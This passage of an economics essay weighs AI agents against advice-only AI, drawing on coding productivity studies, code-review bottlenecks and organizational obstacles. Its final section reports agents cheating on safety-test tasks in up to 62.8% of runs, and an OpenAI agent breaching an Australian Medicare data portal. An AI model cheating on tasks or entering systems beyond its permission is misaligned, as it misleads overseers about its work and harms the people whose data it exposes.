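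The trial would have to be large because profits vary so much between firms. Suppose that profit averages $1,000 a month, with a standard deviation of $1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $100 gain, the trial would need about 1,600 firms in each group. If advice raised profit by $50 and the agent raised it by $100, the trial would need about 6,300 firms in each group to detect the difference. Researchers could reduce these numbers by measuring profit every month and adjusting for what each firm earned before the trial. If that halved the unexplained standard deviation, 1,600 firms in each group would be enough to detect the $50 difference.

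An online marketplace could probably manage a trial of that size. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer that measured the effect of AI on sales, with samples ranging from 30,000 to up to 13 million subjects. Most were short, and they compared having AI with not having it. A marketplace could instead give some sellers recommendations about prices, product descriptions and stock, and let the same model make those changes for others. This would test only the work sellers do on a computer, so measuring the effect on physical work would still require a trial with shops or workshops.

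Researchers would struggle to keep the comparison group from using AI, since any owner can open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose advice is really worth $60 a month and an agent $100, so s is 60%. If half of the comparison group gets equally good advice elsewhere, that group earns an extra $30 on average. Researchers would measure gains of only $30 and $70, and would estimate s at 43%. To avoid this error, they would have to record how much AI every firm used and correct for it, or compare firms that already had advice with firms that had advice and also got an agent. The second design would be simpler, but it would measure only what action adds, not advice's share of the total gain.

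## What happens where AI agents already do the work

Many companies already let AI agents write code, run programs and deal with customers. If human execution was limiting the value of AI, these companies should now be finishing much more work. Software companies offer the best evidence, because almost every change to a program leaves a dated record of who made it.

### What people ask AI to do

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted. According to a United Nations University summary, 49% of messages were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing" (requests to perform a task, such as drafting a document), and 11% were "expressing" a thought without expecting any action. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing".

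The 56% doesn't measure demand for agents, although these figures seem to support the critics because people at work mostly want tasks done. A typical "doing" request is for text, which the user then has to send, file or act on. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. A system that only edits and drafts is still advice-only AI.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, classifies a conversation as "automated" if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automated, compared with about 50% of use on its chat site. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* of January 2026 (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that collaborative use made up just over half of conversations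 on the chat site, while automated use still dominated the programming interface. Automated use includes some tasks that advice-only AI could do, such as "translate this document", an example from the June edition (Anthropic, 2026).

What people delegate also depends on the product they use. In the June figures, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Someone using a chatbot that can't place an order will ask it which supplier to choose, even if they would rather have it deal with the supplier.

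Usage logs also count a request for a pancake recipe the same as a request for advice on buying a company. And people may use an agent without expecting better results. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to make similar or even worse ones with much less effort. Saving effort has value, but usage logs don't measure that value or any loss in quality.

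The June edition reports that users exchanged about 1.5 times as many messages with Claude on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. Claude also produced more per exchange. This suggests that people stayed involved in the better-paid work instead of handing it over entirely, though harder tasks may simply take longer to discuss.

### Who makes the decisions when an agent writes code

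Coding logs show more directly how people and agents divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the important decisions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average.

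Many of those execution decisions are about what code to write, which advice-only AI could also decide. But it could only explain how to operate software, such as how to deploy or monitor it. Operating software was the main activity in about 17% of sessions, and that share grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months.

Users' knowledge of the problem made a large difference. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. The rate was 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better, after adjusting for the kind of task and its estimated value. As with the Kenyan business owners, people who already had good judgment got more from the AI, even though this AI could act as well as advise. However, a language model inferred both the users' expertise and most of the successes from the transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't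 see whether anyone later used the code.

### How much more software do agents produce?

Some of the largest reported gains are in Anthropic's own code. In an October 2026 securities filing, covered by the news site Infobae, the company said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

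Neither number measures finished products. An agent may write 1,000 lines where a careful programmer would have written 100, and code that engineers throw away after an experiment counts as much as code that customers use. Revenue is a closer measure of economic value. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's employment report, puts the company's revenue per employee at two to four times that of Google and Meta when they were the same age. But Anthropic sells a product in very high demand, so its revenue might have grown quickly even if agents hadn't written any of the code.

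*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares 192 of the company's engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters' code output rose substantially, and engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone who started using an agent in the same month as a large new project would have written more code that month anyway.

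Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, had a much larger comparison group. They used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all, and followed the work from the first line of code to the finished feature. They distinguished assistants, which suggest code, from agents, which can complete tasks semi-autonomously. In the table, a commit is a saved change to a program, and a pull request is a larger change that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

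| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change |

The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished output. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were completing the same number of tasks but larger ones.

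If pull requests were what firms wanted, assistants would have captured 22% of the agents' gain, a low s of the kind critics predict. But both gains in finished work are too close to zero to calculate s. The 22% figure also compares different technologies, because many of the assistants were older and weaker than the agents.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar drop between code and products. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The 180% gain in commits came with smaller gains of 50% in the number of projects and 30% in software releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately,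 but total use of apps did not rise.

From these results, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. At 0.25, the weak-link formulas imply that eliminating the human effort in half of a job would raise output by 26% if people stayed in their old tasks, and by about 150% if they moved to the remaining ones. The one-half is only a guess, but the 30% rise in releases is much closer to 26%, possibly because developers kept producing code instead of moving to the work that comes after it.

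Other studies find moderate gains in coding output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, but notes that merged pull requests are not a direct measure of the value delivered. Chen and Stratton describe their estimates as consistent with earlier ones, including those in Sarkar's 2025 study of a coding agent's release, but toward the low end.

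The share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor guide to the gain in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions of US developers on GitHub but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where the AI share of pull requests reached about 90%. If developers had kept writing as many pull requests as before, the total would have risen tenfold. It only doubled, which means that developers wrote about 80% fewer themselves and that much of the AI's work replaced theirs.

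Agents may still come to produce much more finished software than they did in these studies. New code can take months to become a product, and the gains at the company in He and colleagues' study increased as developers gained experience. It took ten months to reach management's target of a doubling. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old systems. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and He and colleagues' in April, before the strongest current agents existed.

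Like the larger software trials, these studies measure the effect of adopting a tool. They do not compare an AI that acts with the same AI limited to giving advice. Even trials that compare AI with no AI are getting harder to run, because many developers now decline to join if they might have to work without it. If those who decline are the ones who gain most from AI, the trials will understate its benefit.

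### Checking becomes the slow step

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review, in which a colleague reads a change and approves it or asks for corrections. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

He and colleagues studied the same problem over 28 months. Their company had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and each reviewer ended up with about twice as many to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers later reversed changes at the same rate as before, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, although that measure would miss problems that take a year to appear.

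Industry data suggest the same thing. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites an analysis of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing engineering teams. The analysis compared each organization's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use. In the high-use periods, the median time a code change spent in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more changes were merged without any review. Other changes between the periods may have contributed to these increases.

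At Anthropic, agents face this delay whenever they ask a person for something. By August 2026, in sessions that employees started themselves, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Yet agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in those sessions waiting for a human, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session works for two hours and waits for eight, so doubling its speed saves one hour, while halving people's response time saves four.

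Employees couldn't possibly read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long it would take an employee to read a week of agent output at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

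A week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to leave most of what agents write unread. But much of it, such as notes on failed attempts, may not need a reader. Hochstein also points out that the employment report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, unlike an idle employee, so the 80% is a loss only if it delays something valuable.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this pattern across the economy. They argue that as machines make it cheap to carry out work, people's capacity to verify it will become the main limit on growth.

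Slow review also narrows the gap between agents and advice-only AI, because both need their work reviewed. Suppose a software change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. An agent writes it without taking any of a person's time. Advice-only AI also writes the code, but a developer spends an hour running it and passing back the errors. If review still takes two hours, output per hour of human work rises fivefold with the agent and 3.3-fold with advice, so s is 58%. If review takes four hours because nobody on the team knows the new code, output per hour rises 2.5-fold with the agent and twofold with advice, so s is 67%.

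The developer who ran the code by hand might also understand it better and review it faster. But a firm that stopped reviewing code would benefit far more from the agent, because advice would still take an hour of the developer's time.

Recent hiring at these companies offers some encouragement to defenders of advice-only AI. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, and less on technical expertise and implementation skills. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. In January 2026, an Anthropic economist told reporters that Claude could produce an overview of research in minutes, but that its real value depended on the user's ability to evaluate it (Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026)).

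But judgment may have become scarce at Anthropic because agents took over so much of the execution. Execution could still be the bottleneck in a firm where people carry out every step. The defenders' claim is about that kind of firm, so evidence from companies that rely heavily on agents can't confirm it.

Advice can also make agents more useful. An AI reviewer that reads a change and lists its faults is giving advice, and He and colleagues' company came to depend on such reviewers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team that builds Claude Code sent one pull request through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. LawZero plans to divide the work in the same way, using its predictor as a guardrail on other systems. Advice and action are complements in this arrangement, and the value of the advice depends partly on having agents to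 check.

### Permission, contracts and crowded markets

Even an agent whose work needed no checking would have to deal with people and organizations that may not accept it. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, ranks five obstacles to using agents, from easiest to hardest:

1. explaining the task to the agent
2. making sure it tries to do that task
3. getting the intended result when it deals with other agents and people
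4. getting it the information and help it needs from others
5. persuading partners, customers and regulators to let it act

Better AI could overcome the first two obstacles, but the others depend on people with their own interests. An employee may hide how useful a new part would be, or try to sway the agent's choice because their career depends on it. Bryan imagines an agent negotiating a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could understand, and asks who would sign it and be liable for it.

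Some of these obstacles would also apply to advice. A manager who signs the long contract on an AI's recommendation understands it no better than one whose agent negotiated it. But a firm can use advice without other firms recognizing a machine as its representative, and a worker can often start using a chatbot without anyone's permission. By contrast, Bryan argues that organizations have to change before they can use agents most productively, so the benefits of agents will lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years.

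Bryan draws a comparison with farming in 1885. A farmer could soon replace a gas lamp with an electric light or drive to market in a car, but tractors and electric water pumps eventually did far more for productivity. Tractors needed new plows, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics, so thirty years later many farmers still had not received most of the benefit.

A long delay in adopting agents would temporarily raise the relative value of advice. Suppose advice adds £10 million a year to an industry's output from now on, and agents will add £30 million a year starting in five years, once contracts and rules have changed. Until then, firms get £10 million a year from advice in either case. Over ten years, advice alone adds £100 million, while advice followed by agents adds £200 million, so s is 50% over the decade but only one-third in later years.

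Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Because every company already used Claude, the interviews can't show how much reorganizing without AI would have achieved.

When AI agents make a task easier to carry out, they can also create work for the people on the receiving end. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which now take so little effort that many firms receive several times as many as before. An applicant who sends 100 applications instead of ten may be better off, but if every applicant does this, employers have ten times as much to read and the number of jobs stays the same. A trial that gave agents to a few applicants would therefore overstate the benefit of giving them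 to everyone. Advice-only AI also increases the number of applications by drafting the letters, but applicants still have to submit each application themselves.

### The cost of agents' mistakes

V₂, the value of work when AI may act, has to account for the damage agents do. In O-ring terms, an agent that carries out a step replaces a source of human error with its own errors. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Agents cheated on tasks in 0.8% of runs with the best model and 62.8% with the worst. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test safety, so the rates may be different in ordinary work, but the choice of model clearly matters a lot.

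To see how these rates could affect a firm, suppose an agent saves £30 of a person's time on each job, and an unnoticed cheat costs £500 to fix. Checking costs £10 per job and catches every cheat. When a check finds one, a person has to redo the work and the firm loses the £30 saving.

| Share of jobs with a cheat | Net gain per job without checking | Net gain per job with checking |
|---|---|---|
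| 0.8% | £26 | £20 |
| 62.8% | a loss of £284 | £1 |

With the more reliable agent, the firm gains most by skipping the check, which would also ease the shortage of reviewers. Checking the less reliable agent's work uses up nearly all of the gain, so advice that saved even £5 a job would be worth more. Differences between models can therefore change s as much as differences between jobs can.

The result also depends on how much the worst mistakes cost. If an unnoticed cheat costs £10,000, the firm loses £50 a job when it doesn't check the work, even with the agent that cheats 0.8% of the time. It would then have to keep a human reviewer to catch cheating in fewer than one job in 100, and would probably struggle to keep that reviewer attentive.

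Some of the damage falls on people outside the firm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government still had to respond, and patients may be less willing to trust the system with their records. A count of OpenAI's code or finished projects would not include any of these effects.

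An AI that could only answer questions could not have entered the portal itself. But people who follow bad advice also cause damage, and nobody publishes a comparable record of it. Researchers can count the harm agents do, but to tell how much of it comes from letting the AI act, they would also need to know how often people make harmful mistakes when they carry out the same tasks on an AI's advice.
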